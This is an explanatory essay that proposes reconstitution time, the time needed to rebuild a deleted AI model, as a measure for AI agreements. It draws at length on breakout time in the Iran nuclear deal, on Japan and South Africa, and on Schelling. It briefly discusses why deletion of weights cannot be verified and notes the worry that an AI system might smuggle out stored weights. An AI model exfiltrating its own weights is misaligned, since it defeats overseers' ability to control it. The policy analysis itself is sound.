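# Reconstitution time as a measure of giving up an AI capability

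## What is left after an AI model is deleted

Reconstitution time is how long a company or state that has given up a capability, here a powerful AI model, would need to regain it, given what it kept and the effort it makes. Giving up a capability, or relinquishment, can mean deleting the model, dismantling the machines behind it or handing them over to someone else. In most of these cases the company or state keeps much of what it would need to rebuild. A developer that deletes its best model today still has the chips, data and people that produced it, and could start producing it again tomorrow. The idea of measuring the time to rebuild comes from nuclear disarmament, where specialists faced the same problem with bombs. The case for the measure is that an agreement could make regaining a capability slow, even though it cannot make it impossible.

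Estimating that time takes some knowledge of how developers make a model, and of which parts of the process outlast the result.

### How developers make a frontier model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by programmers. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly everything the trained model can do depends on these numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the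 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. For the leading models with public weights, the file containing them is about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, and fits on a portable disk.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can stop being one without changing. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights on their own machines and sell access.

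Training a model takes compute, meaning chips and the computing work they do. Researchers measure that work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ (four trillion trillion) FLOP.

To make a model, developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean it, filter out harmful content and remove duplicates. This can take a great deal of labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts. Researchers also do many smaller training runs to test a design, a mixture of data or a setting before committing the full budget to it. Experiments and training together can take up much of a laboratory's computing power. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist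 Gan (2026) assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half of its compute for research on stronger models, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for customers.

The final training run comes next and produces the model's weights in a single large run. Developers usually call this stage pre-training, because more training follows. It lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet very useful.

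Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, testing as they go. This stage takes moderate compute and a lot of skilled labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use. Finally, engineers add software that lets the model search the web, use tools and work through long tasks. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

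A developer that deletes the finished assistant but keeps the base model only has to repeat post-training to rebuild the assistant. If it also deletes the base model but keeps a snapshot from the last week of the final training run, it has to repeat at most a week of that run as well. Rebuilding would take close to the original effort only if the developer deleted all of these files.

### What deletion removes

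If the developer erases every copy of the model, nobody can run, alter or steal it, and the only way to get it back is to train it again. This helps outside observers a great deal, because training a model is far harder to hide than using one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a few GPUs in a single cluster can run it. Those few GPUs would fit in a cupboard, but training needs a very large building and the electricity supply to go with it.

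An outsider, however, cannot confirm that the developer erased every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Many copies of a model exist before it is even finished, because training spreads working copies of the weights across different chips and the software saves snapshots throughout. Tamper-proof logs of the whole process would help, but someone could still extract the weights from secure hardware through a side channel, which means reading physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. The developer is better placed to do this than an outside thief. An honest government that had wiped every copy would therefore have no way to convince its rival that it had.

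Proving that a model has been kept is much easier than proving that it has been deleted. *Proof of retention*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sketches a scheme in which a laboratory registers a digital fingerprint of the weights and then regularly posts a small attestation that anyone can verify. An outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the registered file is the real model. Such a scheme could not prove deletion, because checking one file does not show whether copies exist elsewhere.

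Some developers have also committed to keeping model weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to retain the weights of every model that sees significant use, inside or outside the company, for at least the company's lifetime. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks this promise should not hold if a model is dangerous enough, because an outsider might steal the stored weights or an AI system might smuggle them out. A treaty that required deletion would still conflict with a public commitment by at least one leading company.

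### What deletion leaves behind

Even a complete and honest deletion removes only the weights. The chips are the largest item left over. Gan points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research all use the same chips. A company that withdraws its best model could therefore use many of the chips that were serving its customers for training. If the stock of chips keeps growing after the deletion, the repeat run also gets faster each month.

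Chips are easier to inspect than weights because they are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology. An agreement could also require the parties to dismantle data centres, though a state with access to chips can rebuild. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

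The training data also survive. Most of the raw material is still on the internet, and the cleaned and filtered version, which took the labour to produce, is on the developer's disks. The developer very probably also has large numbers of the deleted model's answers, and could train a successor on them, a technique known as distillation.

The code and the training records are also left. The code includes the programs that prepare the data and keep thousands of chips working in step. The records are easy to overlook but may be more valuable. They show which designs the researchers tried, which failed, what settings the final run used and how it behaved along the way. The developer had to run all those experiments to find out what to do, but the second time it can look up the answer and go almost straight to the final run. A treaty could require the destruction of records too, but they are files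 like the weights, so copies could be hidden, and they are far smaller.

Deleting a model does not erase what its researchers and engineers know, and some of their skill was never written down. Barnett notes that the number of researchers able to advance the frontier is still fairly small. Losing a few dozen of them could therefore slow a rebuilding effort, and a government that quietly recruited them into a secret programme would run some risk of other governments noticing.

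No single developer can withdraw published research. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, as "almost impossible" to reverse. Once a better training method is published, anyone can use it, including a developer that gave up its model before the method appeared. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish methods for training efficiently across scattered computers, and these methods would also make a forbidden training run harder to detect.

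Deleting one company's weights does not affect its competitors' models or the open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer can build on these models, learn from them, and use them to do part of the research. How much they help is disputed. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that current open-weight models are too weak to improve themselves, that laboratories behind the frontier lack the compute to make up for this, and that the gap to the best private models is probably widening. Its pseudonymous author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The compute argument is strong for small laboratories but much weaker for a frontier developer that has deleted its best model and kept its data centres, because that developer has the compute the others lack.

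Outsiders cannot fully list what any particular company would have left after deleting a model, because developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the main gaps in the evidence. In general, though, deleting a model leaves the means of producing it in place.

An inspector has no reliable way to find out whether a developer still has a capability, but can at least start estimating how long the developer would need to regain it, because there are chips to count, staff to interview and published research to read. The estimate will be a range, possibly a wide one, and it assumes that no copy of the model survived. If the developer has a hidden copy, regaining the capability takes only as long as loading a file onto a few GPUs. Barnett proposes to keep monitoring what the developer's chips are running after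 the deletion, but concedes that the weights may have been copied elsewhere before the monitoring began. Barnett would rather governments prevented the training of catastrophically dangerous models. That is surely the better plan for models that nobody has trained yet, but it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

### Why the question is live

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for governments to agree to halt or reverse frontier AI development. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, under a coalition led by the United States and China. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the same two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes keeping AI progress reversible as part of the plan. The proposal that goes furthest,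 from September 2026, would destroy the weights of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. A bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development.

None of this is close to happening. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted him in an article urging talks. Industry executives also disagree. Some with links to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose one, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

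Governments have made only modest agreements so far. In September 2026 the United States and China decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work. That month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

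No agreement in force defines reconstitution time for AI or sets a figure for it. The closest measure in the AI literature may be Gan's "catch-up time", the number of months a trailing country needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped. But the trailing country is reaching that level for the first time, while a developer that has deleted a model has reached it before. In nuclear policy, negotiators chose a length of time and built the 2015 deal with Iran around it, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having the material for one bomb.

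## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

Breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For Iran, "enough" means 25 kilograms of uranium-235, one form of uranium. The figure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency calls this amount a significant quantity, though a bomb could contain less. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that this is roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture, and that the agency uses it to decide how often inspectors must visit a site.

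Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium by turning it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules outward. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in cascades. About 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 per cent contains the 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center.

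Iran's breakout time depends mainly on how many centrifuges it has, how much enrichment work each can do in a year, how much enriched uranium it already holds, and how enriched that uranium is.

### Counting the work

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns them into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, known as tails. Let f, p and w be the proportion of uranium-235 in each. The work, S, is

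S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either one, so S measures how far the plant has separated them. According to course notes from MIT, S is proportional to the total flow of gas through an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and equipment needed.

To make one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), leaving 0.4 per cent in the tails, a plant needs (0.9 − 0.004) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.004), or about 288 kilograms of feed, of which about 287 become tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 1.758 + (287.1 × 5.473) − (288.1 × 4.869), or about 170 SWU. A bomb's worth, at 28 kilograms, takes about 4,700 SWU. Leaving 0.3 per cent in the tails uses less uranium but takes about 5,400 SWU. Specialists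 usually round to 5,000.

Breakout time is the enrichment work needed for one bomb divided by the work the centrifuges do in a year. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Heinonen and Henderson (2015) report in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that the US government rated an IR-1 at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,060 machines do about 4,550 to 5,060 SWU a year, and enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes 12 or 13 months. Iran's own figure was 0.66 SWU per machine, which gives about 3,340 SWU a year and a breakout time of a year and a half.

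All of this assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to show how much starting with enriched uranium would help. The first three rows of the table give Henderson's figures, and the last row comes from the formula above. The final column shows how long the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would take at 1 SWU a year each, if they worked perfectly and had enough feed.

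| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one bomb's worth | Share of work already done | Time for 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 170.42 | about 4,700 | none | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 63.29 | about 1,760 | 63% | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 17.70 | about 490 | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | about 4.4 | about 120 | 97% | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and at 20 per cent only four are left. A country with a stock of enriched uranium has therefore already done much of the work of reaching 90 per cent.

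### From three months to twelve

Before the first interim agreement, in November 2013, US officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted that stock.

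Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. The White House had already published the agreement's main limits that April in *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
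| Types used for enrichment | IR-1, with 1,000 stronger IR-2m machines installed | IR-1 only | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20% until the interim agreement | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | enriching | no enrichment | 15 years |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | at least 12 months | 10 years |

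Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a negotiator, told a White House press briefing that it took "three numbers together" to get to a year: the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment. The year was "an absolute, unshakeable requirement", but the Americans could adjust the stock and the centrifuges a little to reach it. The measure was useful in practice because Iran cared a great deal about how many centrifuges it kept, and the negotiators could let it keep more in return for a smaller stock. In 2015 Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* had predicted in May 2014 that Iran would almost certainly refuse to cut them to a fraction of their number.

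The permitted 300 kilograms would still save Iran about 800 SWU, and an ideal plant could then finish in nine or ten months, but Iran's cascades are far from ideal. Albright and Burkhard (2020) correct for this with computer simulations in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. They estimate 12.4 months for January 2016, when the deal took effect, which is close to the official figure.

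The one-year breakout time was temporary. From the eleventh year of the deal, Iran could start replacing IR-1s with better machines, and President Obama told NPR (2015) that by years 13 to 15 breakout times could have shrunk "almost down to zero". *Uranium* contains conflicting estimates for year 15, with some contributors expecting a return to two or three months and others a few weeks.

### Why a year

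The one-year figure seems to have come from a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One-Year Breakout Really Mean?*, from early 2015, traces the figure's first prominent mention to Samore, who said that a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, a one-year breakout time was the declared aim of the secretary of state, John Kerry, and by early 2015 Britain's foreign secretary was calling it the "key red line" of the six powers. A year was meant to leave time to detect a violation, impose sanctions and, if they failed, attack.

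In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet, Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, divided breakout time into detection and action. If Iran broke the deal openly, inspectors would know within about two weeks, and the agency's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid the work, laboratory analysis of dust samples would take at least two months, and a second round would take at least another month. In *The Iran Time Bomb* (2015), Heinonen, former CIA director Michael Hayden, and Iran scholar Ray Takeyh argued that institutions would use up much of the remaining time. They expected US intelligence agencies to take months to agree, the IAEA to spend months arguing with Iran over access, and the UN Security Council to take months more.

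Whether a year was enough therefore depended on how governments planned to respond. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, wrote in *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so it made little difference whether breakout took six, 12 or 24 months. New sanctions work much more slowly. The physicist Robert Goldston, whom the Wisconsin Project quotes, thought it "illusory" that they would change Iran's mind within a year. Robert Einhorn, a former US official, argued in the Brookings Institution's *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014) that a longer timeline had to be combined with early detection and a response that Iran's leaders would believe in and fear.

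### The fall after 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the director of national intelligence still put breakout time at about 12 months. Iran began to exceed the limits in the middle of 2019. Albright and Burkhard estimated that breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by February 2020, within a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Much of that range came from uncertainty about whether most of the new stock was enriched to 3.5 or 4.5 per cent. The Arms Control Association estimated three to six months for June 2020.

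Later estimates were much shorter. In March 2022 a State Department official put the time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran had installed more and better centrifuges, but its uranium stock mattered at least as much. It had begun enriching to 60 per cent, and the IAEA estimates that it holds 440.9 kilograms of gas at up to that level. Starting from 60 per cent, even the 5,060 old machines that the deal allowed would need only about nine days to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb (last row of the first table). There has been no comparable public estimate since the air strikes of June 2025, after which the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

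Iran's growing knowledge also shortened its breakout time. Before the strikes, State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the deal would have lengthened breakout time, but to less than a year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges in the meantime. Without that experience, it would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout, according to the former intelligence official Eric Brewer. Iran could have returned to the deal's limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and inspectors could have checked both, but its breakout time would still have been less than a year.

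### A bomb's worth of uranium is not a bomb

The most common complaint about breakout time is that it leaves out the steps after Iran has the gas. Iran would have to convert the gas to powder and then metal, shape the core, add explosives and detonators, and fit the device to a missile. The Crisis Group estimated that these steps would take six to 18 months. In 2023 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, told Congress that Iran needed "several months", but did not explain his estimate. The Arms Control Association cites leaked Israeli estimates from June 2020 of six months for the material and about two years for a bomb. People who think "three months" means a finished weapon are therefore more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

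The steps can overlap, however. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence estimated that the weapon work would also take a year, but assumed Iran could do it while enriching, so the total was still about a year.

One bomb would also be of little use. Gary Gambill of the Foreign Policy Research Institute argued in 2015 that Iran would have to test a device before anyone believed in it, and that the test would use up its only bomb. Two bombs' worth of material would be enough only if the test worked, and Gambill noted that North Korea's first two tests had failed. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2020) considered an arsenal of five warheads, the goal Iran had set when it began weapons work decades earlier, and found that Iran could not dash to such an arsenal within a practical length of time with its known capacity.

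Albright and Burkhard give a good reason why breakout time still covers only the production of material. Enrichment needs large plants and uranium that inspectors can weigh, but a few specialists could do the weapon work at secret sites, and other countries might learn of it only when Iran tested a bomb. Getting the material is the last step that outsiders have a good chance of seeing. Breakout time is a poor forecast of when Iran will have a usable weapon, but it works better as an estimate of how long other countries have before they lose sight of the process.

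### What Iran kept

The deal removed about 13,000 centrifuges from Iran's plants and stored them under IAEA seal, along with their piping and electronics, rather than destroying them. In *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* (2015), written for the Belfer Center, the University of Texas political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that the real breakout time under the deal was three months, not twelve. Kuperman reasoned first that a simple implosion bomb might need only 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27, which would cut the time from 12 months to six. Second, Iran could convert part of its 20 per cent enriched uranium from solid back into gas, which would cut it to four. Third, Iran could reinstall stored centrifuges, starting with the 1,000 IR-2ms, each equivalent to three to five IR-1s, which would cut it to three.

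The first step is doubtful. In *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* (2015), Samore and Graham Allison replied that experts expect a first bomb to need more material, not less. Richard Nephew, a former US negotiator with Iran, added in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that a country risking so much would want certainty and not gamble on a small design. The final deal addressed most of the second step. It capped the total stock at 300 kilograms, counting every chemical form except uranium already made into reactor fuel, and barred Iran for 15 years from running a plant to turn fuel back into gas.

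The stored centrifuges are harder to account for. Kuperman accused the Obama administration of assuming that Iran would reinstall none of them. That seems wrong, because Nephew wrote that the time needed to reinstall them was a significant part of the official calculation. But Albright and Burkhard found that the US Department of Energy had counted only the old IR-1s. Including the IR-2ms cuts Albright and Burkhard's estimate from 12.4 months to seven or eight. They say that senior officials privately admitted the omission to one of them, while the deal's supporters kept citing twelve months in public. Iran put a cascade of IR-2ms back into operation early in its breaches of the deal, which suggests that leaving them out was a mistake.

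In 2016 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, claimed that Iran could reinstall the rest of its centrifuges and restore its old capacity in 45 days. Heinonen thought this plausible in *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Nephew pointed out that Iran's fastest pace had been about 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next, and that carelessly installed machines tend to break. The only real precedent was North Korea, which, as Gambill noted, reversed the disabling of its nuclear equipment faster than experts had expected.

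Nephew thought destroying the centrifuges would be the worst option. They wear out, so Iran would have demanded a factory to make replacements, and a busy legal factory is excellent cover for a secret one. With a large store of spares, Iran had no excuse to make more. So it may sometimes be safer to leave a country with equipment that shortens its breakout time, if inspectors can watch that equipment and the alternative is a production line they can't monitor.

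The 300-kilogram limit had a different weakness, because Iran kept producing uranium and had to keep disposing of the surplus. Heinonen estimated that it was making about 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month in 2016, enough to halve the breakout time within a few months if it accumulated. Gambill called such a buildup a "creepout". Iran could claim a fault in a conversion plant or a delayed shipment, and few governments would go to war over such a delay.

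These disputes explain how experts with the same public data could put the time under one deal anywhere from three months to a little over twelve. Heinonen and Henderson estimated seven or eight months because they took a remark of Salehi's to mean that an IR-1 could do 1.3 SWU a year. The experts differed over how well the centrifuges ran, how much uranium a bomb needs and what Iran would do with its spares, but not over how many centrifuges Iran had. They disagreed less about the deal's effect than the range of estimates suggests. Even at seven or eight months, the deal had roughly tripled the time, and of these critics only Kuperman thought it had achieved almost nothing.

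### Secret sites

All these estimates assume that Iran would use plants the inspectors know about, but US officials thought it was more likely to use hidden ones. Iran built both of its enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret and admitted to them only after others had exposed them. The Crisis Group pointed out that North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Libya had also tried to work in secret. *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton 2014) argues that the danger to worry about was this kind of "sneak-out", and that the United States needed to rethink its strategy accordingly. A hidden plant makes the official breakout time meaningless, much as a hidden copy of the weights would make the estimated time to rebuild a deleted AI model meaningless. Albright and Burkhard estimated that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about 3.1 months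 if it started with low-enriched uranium.

That proviso matters, because such a plant would need around 900 to 1,250 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and the deal left Iran with 300. The negotiators also tried to prevent secret enrichment through inspections. The IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotors for 20, so that a secret programme would need a secret supply chain as well as a secret building. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment since the deal. But Iran stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021, which makes the absence of evidence less reassuring.

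### Capacity and intent

Breakout time measures what a country could do, not what its leaders want, and the Arms Control Association regards this as the measure's most important limit. As breakout time fell in 2019 and 2020, Iran told inspectors about each step in advance and said it would reverse the steps if the other parties kept their side of the deal. The association read this as bargaining over sanctions. It advised combining limits on enrichment with efforts to change the reasons Iran might have for wanting a bomb, since no agreement could remove the knowledge Iran already had.

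Obama, by contrast, told NPR that the deal was worth having because nobody could count on the Iranian government changing. A limit on capacity still holds if leaders' intentions are unknown or may shift. Gambill doubted that the extra time would help, arguing that a government already racing for a bomb was unlikely to reconsider partway, and that Iran might be less likely to start if it believed air strikes were the only possible response than if it expected months of diplomacy. The point about deterrence is reasonable, but it relies on Iran believing the threat, and it leaves the other side with no milder option if the evidence is ambiguous.

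Iran's behaviour gives some support to the view that the capacity to build a bomb is separate from the intent to build one. The Crisis Group observed in 2015 that Iran had been less than six months from a bomb's worth of uranium for four years without rushing to produce it. The later period is more striking because, from at least March 2022 until the strikes of June 2025, Iran was about a week from that amount, and in 2025 US intelligence still judged that it was not building a weapon.

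## Latent nuclear states and the time to rebuild after disarmament

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had what specialists call nuclear latency. A latent state has the plants, material and skills to build a bomb but has not built one. Some countries became latent almost by accident, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Others stay latent on purpose, a strategy that Levite's *Never Say Never Again* calls hedging. A hedging government keeps the option of getting a weapon fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years.

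Ariel Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had started towards a bomb and then stopped, paused or hedged. Levite gave the United States most of the credit, for creating a political climate that encouraged them to hold back, and warned that some governments might start again if conditions changed.

Counting latent nuclear states is easier than estimating how long each would need to build a weapon. *Almost Nuclear*, by Fuhrmann and Tkach, lists every known facility for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Its 253 entries cover 1939 to 2012 and include a laboratory in Algeria. The list shows which states have done the hardest kind of work at some scale, but a state with only a laboratory would need years longer to produce bomb material than one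 with a factory.

A state can benefit from latency without building a bomb. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state can offer to stop its program in return for concessions, and that this works best at a middle level of capability. A government with very little capacity cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one that almost has a bomb cannot credibly promise to stop. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) adds that a latent state that shows no restraint may provoke the attack it hoped to deter. Iran's recent history fits both arguments, since it used each breach of the 2015 deal to press for sanctions relief and ended up with its plants in ruins.

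### Japan and South Africa

Japan has never built a bomb and is Levite's leading example of a hedger. Its government says the country owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. Most of that is in Britain and France, but between eight and nine tonnes are in Japan. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the stock in Japan would be enough for about a thousand.

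Estimates of how fast Japan could build a nuclear weapon differ widely. In 2016 Joe Biden, then US vice-president, said that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". Other commentators tend to say six months to a year. A Japanese government study, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun obtained in 2006, estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen.

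Biden gave no assumptions for his remark, which was surely loose talk. The Japanese officials assumed that Japan would want purer plutonium than its power reactors produce, and so would first have to build a special reactor and a plant to process the fuel. But the US Department of Energy had concluded in 1997 that a state using first-generation designs could make a weak but working weapon from ordinary power-reactor plutonium. A Japanese government willing to settle for a crude device could therefore skip the longest step. Much of the difference between estimates of six months and five years depends on the type of bomb assumed.

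South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk closed the programme around the start of 1990. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the drawings. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked South Africa's account against the enrichment plant's production records and supervised the filling of the test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

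In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity reported that South Africa still held about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and had turned down repeated American requests to give it up. By the standard that negotiators applied to Iran, South Africa's breakout time is zero. Hardly anyone worries about it, because the IAEA inspects the stock and few people suspect the government of wanting a bomb.

There are few public estimates of how long South Africa would need to rebuild a bomb, but the original programme gives a rough upper limit. About five years passed between the decision to develop a device in 1974 and the first bomb with a uranium core in 1979, and the engineers spent much of that time getting the enrichment plant to work. A new team would already have the uranium and would need to build only the device. South Africa's was the simplest type, which fires one piece of uranium into another,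 but most of the people who made it are retired or dead. Several months to two years seems a fair guess.

A developer that deletes an AI model is closer to South Africa's position than to Japan's, but its engineers would be trying to rebuild after months rather than decades, an advantage South Africa has lost.

### The race to rebuild

Since the year after Hiroshima, planners have judged controls on nuclear technology by how much warning they give. In March 1946 a panel of consultants to the US State Department, led by David Lilienthal with Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientist, completed the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The panel thought a ban policed only by inspectors would fail, because so much of the work for power stations and bombs is the same. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants.

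The panel wanted the danger signals to come early enough for other nations to act, alone or together, though it did not expect its plan to make bombs impossible. It also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations that summer.

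In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling worked out what a crisis might be like in a disarmed world. He started from the premise, which few people dispute, that governments can scrap weapons but "nothing can erase the memory of weapons and how to build them".

"Having the bomb" is a matter of degree. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, people asked whether it had the bomb. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalled answering that it hardly mattered whether India had a weapon in store. He compared India to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The useful answer is a schedule that shows how many weapons a government could produce, of what size and by when. The United States needed about five years to build its first two, while India might need a few weeks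 or less. Schelling's schedule adds quantity to reconstitution time, which matters because a government with one bomb is in a very different position from a government with thirty.

Schelling's contested claim is that when a major war breaks out or looks likely, every former nuclear state has to assume that the others are rebuilding, and so must rebuild too. There were no nuclear weapons when war began in 1939, and they were developed during that war. A former nuclear state may well have prepared to rebuild. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator, and Schelling thought that a "responsible" government would make sure it had some available, if only because it had to assume that others would. The first state to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories or threaten them into admitting its inspectors. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep hair-trigger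 plans for rebuilding, and "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

Suppose that country A needs T_A months to rebuild, country B needs T_B, and B notices A's start after d months and begins at once. A then has the only bomb for T_B + d − T_A months. If both need six months and B notices after two, A has the only bomb for two months. If a treaty doubles both rebuilding times to twelve months, that period is still two months, because the added months cancel out. But the time between B noticing and A's first bomb rises from four months to ten. Longer rebuilding times therefore help only if B and its allies can do something useful with the extra months besides racing to rebuild. To shorten the period in which only A has a bomb, a treaty needs faster detection or rebuilding times that favour neither country.

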